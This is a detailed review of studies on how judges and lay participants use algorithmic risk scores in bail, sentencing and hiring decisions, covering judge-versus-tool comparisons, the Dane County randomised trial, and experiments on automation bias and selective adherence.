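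Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or have a new arrest. The judge's misconduct rate is 20%. Researchers then pick the 80 people with the lowest risk scores from the same 100. If 12 of those 80 would have missed court or had a new arrest, the tool's misconduct rate is 15%. The gap is the judge's rate minus the tool's, here 5 percentage points, and a positive gap means the judge did worse. Because the two rates are compared at the same release rate, a judge who is more lenient but ranks defendants as the tool does has a gap of zero.

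At a fixed release rate, a judge who releases someone the tool ranks as too risky must also jail someone who would have been released under the ranking. The table suggests that judges would find it hard to reduce misconduct this way. People released against the tool's advice had a 29% misconduct rate, so a swap reduces misconduct only if the person jailed instead had a risk above 29%, about twice that of the typical person released on the tool's advice.

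The study therefore scores each judge's decisions as a whole, without marking individual overrides as right or wrong, so the 90% is a share of judges.

### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

Some of the people the tool would release were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers addressed this by using the court's rota. The court runs day and night, and a defendant's judge depends mostly on the time of the arrest, so within a shift each judge should see a similar mix of defendants. Recorded facts about the defendants did not predict whether they got a lenient judge, which supports this assumption.

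The researchers took everyone at or below a given score and plotted one point per judge, showing the share of this group the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. At that rate nobody is in jail, so the line gives an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line didn't have to extend far. The researchers repeated this at nine scores to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at different release rates.

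| Share of defendants the tool would release | Estimated misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| 69% | 11.5% |
| 80% | 13.0% |
| 92% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

The last row also serves as a benchmark, because releasing defendants at random would give an expected misconduct rate of 14.7% at any release rate.

The method resembles one that *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used to estimate risk by race in New York. Without it, the records would barely narrow down the share of judges who did worse than the tool. That share would be 98% if every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, and zero if every one would have behaved badly.

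### How the judges compared

On average, misconduct rates among released defendants were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool's at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the share who did better could be between zero and about a fifth.

The 10% is an estimate, not a count of six particular judges. In the raw figures, 76% of judges did worse than the tool, but some of the others probably looked good by luck. The estimate corrects for this by assuming that the true gaps between the judges and the tool follow a bell curve. A second correction that relies less on that shape put the share who did worse at 92%, and other ways of setting the cutoff gave between 87% and 98%.

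The working version also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than chance. This estimate is much less reliable, because it falls to 41% without an adjustment for the time of the shift and rises to 92% with a curved line instead of a straight one.

By these estimates, releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7%, although more people would have missed court or had a new arrest. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 missed court or had a new arrest. Releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to about 147. The 170 or so people in jail would thus have added only about 15, a rate of about 9%, which is lower than the rate among the people judges released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but there is little sign that judges detained the riskiest people.

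A judge who did well in the first half of her cases tended to do well in the second half too, which would be unlikely if the differences between judges were due only to luck.

Angelova and colleagues also report that the 10% of judges beat the tool on fairness, measured as the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the tool, and more accurate judges tended to be among them. But the link between accuracy and fairness appears only when the researchers divide the judges into two groups, and disappears when they use the exact size of each judge's accuracy gap, so the evidence on fairness is weaker than the evidence on accuracy.

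### Useful facts and distracting ones

To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers split the 62 judges into a stronger group of 19 and a weaker group of 43. The stronger group makes up more than 10% of the judges because it includes everyone whose chance of being worse than the tool was below 90%, so some of its members probably did worse than the tool.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores. They also treated facts such as prior arrests and probation similarly. The researchers then built a model that predicted each group's decisions from only the facts the tool uses, and estimated how well the judges would have done if they had always followed their usual pattern.

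| Misconduct rate compared with the tool's | Stronger group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Due to the use of facts the tool also counts | 0.2 points higher | 0.7 points higher |
| Due to everything else | 1.7 points lower | 2.8 points higher |
| Total | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |

Nearly all the difference comes from the middle row, which suggests that facts the tool doesn't use helped one group and misled the other. Some of the difference in that row is probably due to chance, because the researchers used the same results to form the groups.

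Among defendants with the same score and similar records, judges in the weaker group were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, while judges in the stronger group were 3 points less likely. The weaker group also reacted more strongly to a missing phone number. According to the researchers, neither fact does much to predict whether a person will miss court or be arrested again. The stronger judges were more cautious about violent charges involving an adult victim, and about the officers' aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. These differences are only a few points each, and adding the facts from the case files to the model explained little of the gap between the groups.

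The weaker judges set money bail 10 percentage points more often. The stronger ones more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with a victim. Angelova and colleagues see this as a sign that the stronger judges made better use of what they knew about a defendant's needs. The difference also makes the judges' accuracy harder to interpret. If treatment or supervision stops someone from reoffending, the judge has changed the outcome rather than predicted it better, though that would still be a good reason to have the judge there.

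Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone accused of a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. That case should have had no bearing on the judge's other decisions, but over the next four shifts, judges in the weaker group released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants. The stronger group hardly changed, though the difference between the groups just misses the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

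The reaction affected almost only non-white defendants. Among people the tool recommended for release, harsh overrides rose by about 11 percentage points for non-white defendants and did not rise for white defendants. This is better evidence of selective adherence than New York's agreement rates, because it compares judges' decisions with those the same judges made a few shifts earlier.

The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to require money bail. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford, and less to race and gender. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the court records.

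### Do judges have other aims?

A judge may jail a low-risk defendant for some reason other than preventing missed hearings and arrests. Angelova and colleagues argue that this judge is still failing at the assigned task, because the law in this city lets judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. They also repeated the analysis separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, in case judges were deliberately lenient to some groups. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool. This check can't rule out leniency out of sympathy for something the records leave out, such as a sick child at home.

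In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated replacing New York City's judges with an algorithm. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. The simulation compares an algorithm with judges, and it doesn't show whether the judges were mistaken or had other goals.

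*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for whether judges mispredict risk. Suppose a judge releases one group of young defendants, 40% of whom miss court, and jails another group of young defendants, at most 25% of whom would have missed it. Leniency towards the young can't explain the choice, since both groups are young. Private information can't explain it either, because a judge with good information would have jailed the riskier group. The test counts decisions as mistaken only when they contain a contradiction of this kind.

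*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) tests whether judges make mistakes in predicting defendants' risk. It covers the 25 judges with the most cases from 2008 to 2013. At least 20% of them failed the test when only missed court dates counted, and at least 64% failed when new arrests counted too. The judges who failed treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike, and the clearest mistakes were at the two extremes of risk.

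The 20% and 90% figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first is the minimum share of judges whose choices no allowed preference or private fact could justify, and the second is the share who did worse than a particular tool. Rambachan's test still depends on an assumption about which facts judges may care about for their own sake, such as age or the seriousness of the charge. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil objects that who should be in jail is a philosophical and political question. That is a fair objection to letting an algorithm decide, but it doesn't justify a judge's decision to jail the safer of two otherwise similar people.

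### Arrests, missed hearings and a small number of judges

Arrest records are a rough measure of crime, and using them here may favour the tool, because it was built to predict recorded arrests and the study assesses both the tool and the judges on recorded arrests. A judge might recognise that a defendant's record reflects heavy policing and release him, and that decision would count as an error if the police later arrested him for something trivial. The researchers checked how much the results depend on the measure.

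| What counts as misconduct | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court or new arrest | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrest for a violent offence | 94% | 92% |

Judges look best when measured by missed court dates, the outcome that courts record most reliably. Most still did worse than the tool, but few did worse than chance. The 76% figure is more useful for readers who distrust arrest data.

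The sample is harder to defend, because the 62 judges all worked in one city, under a narrow law and with very short hearings. Judges who question defendants and hear from both lawyers might gain useful information, or just more distractions. The study also compares judges who have the tool with the tool alone, so it can't show whether the same judges would have done even worse without a score. A randomised trial can test that.

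### The same label for every judge

It was equally accurate to call the tool assistive for all 62 judges, because each had the authority to override it, and the typical judge did. Yet by these estimates, some judges' overrides were a valuable check on the tool's mistakes, while other judges' overrides added mistakes. The average gap of 2.4 points doesn't show this difference between judges.

A court also could not identify its best judges from the facts it usually has. Override rates, experience, party, a law degree and work as a prosecutor did not distinguish the groups. Only a police background did, and former officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

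Pressing judges to follow the tool more closely may not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

A court could measure each judge directly, but would need a great many cases. The judges in the study averaged about 610 cases each over three and a half years and released about 500 of the defendants. With numbers that small, chance alone can move a judge's misconduct rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the tool.

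## The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could compare a judge's decisions with and without a risk score because the last digit of the case number determined which cases came with one. The trial used the PSA at first hearings. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, examined how the scores changed the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, examined whether the decisions improved. The scores moved the judge slightly closer to the tool's recommendations but did not detectably reduce errors. The detailed results come from the 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

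### Odd and even case numbers

A court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal record.

The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, Dane County's name for release on a written promise to return. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money for cash bail. The judge's choice did not fully determine who went home. Some defendants paid their bail and were released, while others who were given a signature bond stayed in jail because immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold them.

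With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

The trial assigned printouts from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but both papers analyse only the first year, with 12 months of follow-up. They cover 1,891 cases, one for each person arrested. In the later paper, 18% of defendants missed court, 25% had a new arrest and 5% had a new arrest for a violent offence. The earlier paper put the share who missed court at 29%. The researchers updated the data between the two papers, so outcome figures from the two should not be combined.

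The papers appear to describe a single judge. Imai and colleagues write that "the judge" decided the 1,891 cases on 274 dates, and Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the same judge decided with and without the printout. But neither paper gives the number of judges, and the later one refers once to "judges" when describing the data. The results are most safely treated as evidence about one judge, though a colleague may have handled some hearings.

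### A small shift towards the tool

The percentages below follow from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

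The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its output, so the tool's influence does not explain most of the agreement. The printout raised the agreement rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 9.7.

Imai and colleagues conclude that the printout had little overall effect on decisions, but it does seem to have changed who had to pay cash bail. The judge required cash bail more often from people for whom the tool recommended it and less often from everyone else. These two changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate stayed almost the same.

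The figures are good evidence that the judge did not defer strongly to the tool. Even with the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 162 of the 335 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. If the judge had followed every recommendation, 35% of defendants in the printout group would have faced cash bail instead of 26%.

The next table combines bail rates calculated from Imai's counts with agreement figures from Shin's replication code. Shin, a co-author of both papers, wrote *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* so that others could repeat the analysis.

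| | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout | Change in agreement rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 25% | +7.9 points (2.6 to 13.2) |
| Non-white | 27% | 26% | +3.0 points (−3.1 to 9.0) |
| Men | 26% | 28% | +6.5 points (1.9 to 11.0) |
| Women | 21% | 16% | +2.5 points (−6.0 to 11.1) |

The printout may have affected decisions more for white defendants (7.9 points) than for non-white ones (3.0 points), which would be selective adherence, but chance could easily produce a difference that large in a sample of this size. Imai and colleagues found no clear effect on the racial gap among men, and had too few women to test for one among women.

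The researchers did find some evidence that the printout's effect differed by gender. It seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with a higher risk of a violent arrest. This widened an existing gap. In the raw counts, almost all of the leniency towards women was towards non-white women. Of these, 17 of 81 faced cash bail without the printout and 6 of 73 with it, while the rate for white women stayed at 21%. A difference of 11 cases is too small to support a firm conclusion, especially since the researchers also compared five age groups. With that many comparisons, a few are likely to look unusual by chance.

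### Why the missing outcomes cancel out

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. A judge makes the first kind by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and the court can count these cases. A judge makes the second kind by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can count these cases directly because of the selective labels problem.

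The number of unnecessary bail orders equals everyone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, minus those of them who received one. Let *Q* be the share of defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and *G* the share who received one and did behave well. The share with unnecessary bail is then *Q* − *G*. Nobody knows *Q*, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups. If *G*₁ is the share with the printout and *G*₀ the share without it, the change in unnecessary bail is

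(*Q* − *G*₁) − (*Q* − *G*₀) = *G*₀ − *G*₁.

The unknown quantity has disappeared, and the court can count both of the remaining ones. Invented numbers show the same thing.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the printout | With the printout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 550 | 560 | +10 |
| Unnecessary bail if 600 people would have behaved well | 50 | 40 | −10 |
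| Unnecessary bail if 750 people would have behaved well | 200 | 190 | −10 |

Without the printout, the judge made either 250 or 400 errors, depending on a number that nobody knows. The printout reduced errors by 30 in either case.

The calculation also assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That would be false if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour. It would also be false if the printout led the judge to add monitoring or drug tests to more signature bonds, because signature bonds would then carry different conditions, on average, in the two groups. The judge could impose such conditions, but neither paper analyses them.

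Another assumption is that a printout in one case doesn't affect the decision in another. A judge who reads hundreds of printouts could learn how the tool weighs a missed hearing and apply the lesson to odd-numbered cases too. The trial would then underestimate the tool's influence. Imai and colleagues tested whether decisions depended on the share of cases with printouts at the previous day's hearings, and found no evidence that they did. But their simulations showed that the test could reliably detect only large effects, such as one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also wouldn't detect gradual learning over several months.

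The researchers did not have to assume that they knew everything the judge knew, which is a major advantage over the studies based on court records.

The measure of error is weak because it tests whether the judge predicted misconduct, not whether cash bail would have prevented it. Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of defendants would attend court on a signature bond, 13% would attend only if they faced cash bail, and 20% would miss court either way. The later paper counts requiring cash bail from someone in the last group as a correct decision, although it does not make them attend. These estimates are less secure than the cancellation argument because, unlike that argument, they assume that the judge used only facts the researchers had recorded.

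### What the null result leaves open

In Shin's figures for new arrests, the share of defendants who received a signature bond and were arrested again was 1.8 percentage points higher with the printout, and the share with unnecessary bail was 2.4 points higher. The total error rate was therefore 4.2 points higher, with a standard error of 3.6, which gives a 95% interval from 2.8 points lower to 11.2 points higher.

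In 1,000 hearings, the printout might have done anything from preventing 28 errors to causing 112. For new arrests, the data are consistent with either a small benefit or considerable harm, so Ben-Michael and colleagues are too generous when they describe the error rate as unchanged and the estimates as relatively precise. The data make a large benefit unlikely, which should matter to a county that hopes a risk score will make its bail decisions much more accurate.

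The differences for missed court dates and violent arrests were not statistically significant either, and the same was true within each racial and gender group. The trial also found no significant evidence that the judge corrected the tool's errors when rejecting its recommendations. It therefore supports the claim that the judge exercised separate judgement, but it does not show that the judge and the tool together did less harm than the judge alone.

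The printout might still help in certain cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a rule about when to provide it. For new arrests, the best rule they describe would provide it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present, reducing errors by about 1 percentage point. For missed court dates, a rule that favoured lower-risk cases did better, reducing errors by about 3 points. A court shouldn't adopt either rule without another trial, because the two conflict and rules chosen to fit past cases usually do worse on new ones.

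### If the tool had made every decision

The trial had no group in which the tool alone decided bail. The researchers could still calculate what the tool would have recommended in every case and compare that with the judge's decision.

As with the loans that D'Amour studied, the relevant outcomes are missing only where the judge was harsher than the tool. When the judge did not see the printout, the judge required cash bail from 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond. Anywhere from none to all of them might have behaved well on a signature bond, so the researchers can give only a range for the tool's performance.

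The second group of defendants helps to narrow the range. D'Amour explains that researchers can use data from whichever group has more known outcomes, because random assignment makes the groups alike. The 89 people were 9.4% of their group, but the final range for new arrests, based on Shin's figures, was only about 6 percentage points wide for each kind of error.

| Effect of following the tool every time | Compared with the judge alone | Compared with the judge and printout |
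|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 4.0 points lower to 2.0 higher | 5.8 points lower to 0.2 higher |
| Unnecessary cash bail | 6.7 to 12.7 points higher | 4.2 to 10.2 points higher |
| All errors | 2.7 to 14.7 points higher | 1.6 points lower to 10.4 higher |

The ranges allow for the missing outcomes but not for chance, and allowing for chance would widen them. Even after doing so, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail for all three outcomes. The pattern was particularly strong for non-white defendants. The results on missed court dates and new arrests were not significant for white defendants or for women.

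Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better than the tool if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent arrests, the judge was clearly better even if an unnecessary bail order is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for violence. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

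This is evidence for the assistive label. The judge had the authority to reject harsh recommendations, often did so, and probably spared some defendants bail they didn't need. But the judge also provided this protection in cases without the printout, so although the result is a reason to keep the judge, it doesn't justify adding the tool.

The judge may also have done better simply by being more lenient. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, about 11 percentage points more often than the judge required it. If those extra bail orders had been assigned at random, roughly three-quarters would have gone to people who would not have been arrested again, and unnecessary bail would have risen by about 8 points. That increase is within the range in the table, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge was better at telling which defendants were risky. The county could have removed much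 of the gap by changing the scores at which its policy recommended cash bail.

This also explains how the trial can be consistent with Angelova's less favourable findings about overrides. Those findings came from comparisons at the same release rate, whereas the Dane County study compared a fairly lenient judge with a stricter policy.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3, an open language model, in place of the PSA. They gave it the same facts about each defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It also chose unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, in every group they examined. Llama 3 is now several generations old, and it did not have the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said in court, so a newer model with that information might do better.

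### One judge and one year of cases

The intervals in these papers account for chance differences between defendants, but not for differences between judges. If a single judge decided the cases, we could not learn from more of that judge's cases how a colleague would respond to the same printout. The judges in Angelova's study used similar information in very different ways, so another judge in Dane County might have gained more from the scores or followed them more closely.

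The tool was also simple enough for a judge to check its scores against the criminal record on the same printout. A judge who gets a score from a complex model, without a list of the facts behind it, may find it harder to see when the score is wrong.

The published results are provisional. They cover around 40% of the trial's cases and half of the planned two-year follow-up, and Shin warns that the researchers use the data to illustrate their methods, not to draw substantive conclusions. With the full data, the intervals should narrow, and the apparent increase in errors could become a clear harm or disappear.

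The trial can't show what happens after years of use either. In Kentucky and Virginia, the tools' influence faded, but a judge could also come to depend on a score that appears in every file. Half of the cases in Dane County had no score, so the judge had to keep making bail decisions unaided. A judge who receives a score in every case doesn't get that practice.

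## Controlled experiments on deference and selective adherence

In a laboratory or survey experiment, researchers can choose what the advice recommends, whether it is wrong and whom it is about, whereas the Dane County study randomized only which cases came with a printout. Researchers can, for example, write one case file, attach mistaken advice to it and change only the person's name. If participants then decide differently for the two names, the facts of the case can't be the reason.

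A controlled experiment can separate behaviours that look alike in court records. Suppose participants read about a defendant who should be released, and some of them also see mistaken advice to detain. These invented figures show the share who choose detention.

| | Majority name, no advice | Minority name, no advice | Majority name, mistaken advice | Minority name, mistaken advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
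| Automation bias | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Selective adherence | 10% | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Prejudice unrelated to the advice | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

As with the court data, it takes decisions made without advice to tell selective adherence from plain prejudice.

### Three teachers and a score

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments from the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents, so ordinary citizens could plausibly face this decision.

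Participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. One evaluation was positive, one mixed and one negative, and the scores were 8, 6 and 4. The teacher with the lowest score never had the negative evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

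If people defer to algorithms in particular, more of them should drop the teacher who scored 4 when they think the score came from an algorithm.

| | Participants | Dropped the lowest-scoring teacher, algorithm's score | Dropped the lowest-scoring teacher, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
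| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The difference was statistically significant only in study 3, where the algorithm had less influence than the consultants. In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. People choosing at random would have dropped the lowest-scoring teacher a third of the time, so the participants trusted the officer's evaluation more than the score.

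This is good evidence against a general habit of obeying algorithms, but it covers only part of automation bias. The contradicting evaluation appeared in the same table as the score, so nobody had to look for it. A hurried judge who sees a low score and never opens the file makes a different kind of mistake, which this task couldn't produce. The task also had no right answer. Someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy could reasonably have trusted the score of 4 over one officer's opinion.

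### A teacher called El Amrani

In studies 2 and 3, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. The analysis of the surname's effect covers only participants of Dutch descent.

| Dropped the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
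|---|---|---|
| Study 2, all 792 citizens | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 2, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, all 1,203 civil servants | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Study 3, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Study 3, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude from study 2 that people follow advice selectively, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. The result is fragile because its statistical significance depends on the choice of test. Chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time under a test that counts only gaps in the direction they predicted. The figure is about 8%, above the conventional 5% threshold, under the usual test, which counts gaps in both directions.

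The evidence about algorithms is even weaker. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the score, 22 of 189 dropped the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 23 of 216 dropped the one with the Dutch surname. Nearly all of the overall gap came from participants who thought the consultants had produced the score. This difference between the two groups may be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce the bias. But it gives little direct support for the idea that people use an algorithm's advice selectively.

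The task also had no version without a score, and none in which El Amrani had a high one. Participants who were simply more willing to drop a Moroccan-Dutch teacher would have produced the same figures. The court data from Virginia have many gaps, but they include sentences from before judges had recommendations.

### Did a scandal make officials wary?

The civil servants in study 3 were less likely to drop the teacher named El Amrani than to drop one with a Dutch surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was a reaction to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that counted nationality as a risk factor. The government had resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey.

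The scandal could explain both the civil servants' distrust of the algorithm and their treatment of El Amrani. Some direct evidence links it to the distrust. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants', a difference that chance could easily produce. That fits the explanation, but the difference was still in the same direction, and the group is too small to rule out a real effect.

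The explanation is weaker for the second finding. The civil servants also protected El Amrani when the low score came from consultants, so distrust of algorithms can't be the whole reason. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination of any kind. But they may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially since a government-owned research programme had invited them. Or civil servants may already have differed from the public before the scandal. Those in the study were about eight years older on average than the citizens in study 2, and far fewer were women.

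Nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal, so there is no earlier result for comparison. Giving the task to ordinary citizens after the scandal would also have helped. If they too had begun to favour El Amrani, the scandal would be a much better explanation than anything peculiar to officials.

Study 3 did not find the selective adherence that the researchers had predicted, but a teacher with a Dutch surname and a score of 4 was more likely to lose the job than a teacher named El Amrani with the same score.

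### Lay people predicting risk

Two experiments from 2019 used a task closer to bail. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. Some participants also saw a risk score. Both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, so the researchers could measure how far the score moved predictions about each one:

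influence = (average prediction with the score − average without it) ÷ (score − average without it)

Suppose people estimate a 40% risk without the score, and people who see a score of 60% estimate 50%. The score's influence is 0.5, because it moved the estimate halfway towards the score. The calculation starts from estimates made without the score, so any prejudice people already had largely cancels out. When the score raised predictions, its influence was about 26% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also about 36% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score when the defendant was Black.

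This is a more direct sign of selective adherence than the gap in the Dutch study. It still doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the Black and white defendants were different people with different records. Changing the stated race on otherwise identical profiles would have removed that problem.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. Participants were also bad at telling when to trust the score. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

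Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, also studied advice about bail. Participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Telling them how accurate it was, or paying them for correct predictions, made no significant difference. The other 93% would include any cases where a participant's first prediction already matched the algorithm's, so it doesn't measure how often participants rejected the advice.

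Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that these experiments compared an algorithm's advice with no advice, so a human expert's number might have had the same effect. The participants also had no separate evidence that contradicted the score. The 2019 results therefore give an early indication of how far people move towards a score, and for whom, but they can't establish whether people would follow a score that other evidence contradicted.

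### Judges and a defendant's wealth

Experienced judges might use risk scores more evenly than online workers. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) tested this in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had left high school early or a computer technician with a degree, and in whether the file included risk information.

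Palo Alto University's summary of the experiment, *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, gives the estimated chance that a judge would choose jail or prison.

| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Wealthier defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The same risk information made judges harsher towards the poorer man and more lenient towards the wealthier one. These changes almost cancel out, so a court that monitored only its overall incarceration rate would conclude that the information had no effect.

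Skeem and her colleagues think the information changed how the judges interpreted poverty. A hard life can be a reason for mercy when judges think about blame, but it can also suggest that the defendant will offend again when they think about risk. The judges may therefore have found an identical score more alarming when the defendant was poor. Green and Chen (2020) similarly warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a tool can improve predictions of risk without improving decisions if it makes officials neglect their other goals.

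About 85 judges read each version, so each change in the table has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for either change alone. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment may also overstate what happens in court. They deliberately wrote a case in which probation and prison were both defensible, and the judges had only a written file. A defendant's job probably matters less when a judge has more information.

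This experiment is still the best experimental evidence here for selective adherence, because the participants were judges, the defendant's circumstances varied independently of the case, and some judges decided without risk information. But it concerns wealth, so it can't show whether judges would respond to race the same way.

### When a judge and an AI system disagree

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments on whether jurors would side with a judge or an AI system. In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges and help decide both verdicts and sentences. The experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants, concerned defendants who had killed a relative. In every case, either the judge or the AI system recommended prison and the other recommended a suspended sentence. Participants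 gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

It made no significant difference which of the two had recommended prison, but the circumstances of the killing mattered. In the first experiment, the average answer was 3.4 when the defendant had killed a violent husband and 5.2 when she had killed her husband because she was fed up with his illness. The second experiment, about a man who killed his mother, had a similar result.

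Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may defer to judges and AI systems equally. But the participants may have ignored both, or some may have followed the judge while an equal number followed the AI system. A comparison group that received no recommendations would have shown whether the advice mattered. About half of the participants failed a check on whether they had read the case properly, which left 787 and 860 people in the main analyses.

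### Warning people that the advice is biased

If people use advice unevenly, a warning about bias might help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 members of the American public, who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart describing the AI system's supposed ethnic bias. The simulated advice was right exactly half the time.

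Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with about 50% of them, so the advice had some influence even though it was worthless. Accuracy stayed at around 60% throughout.

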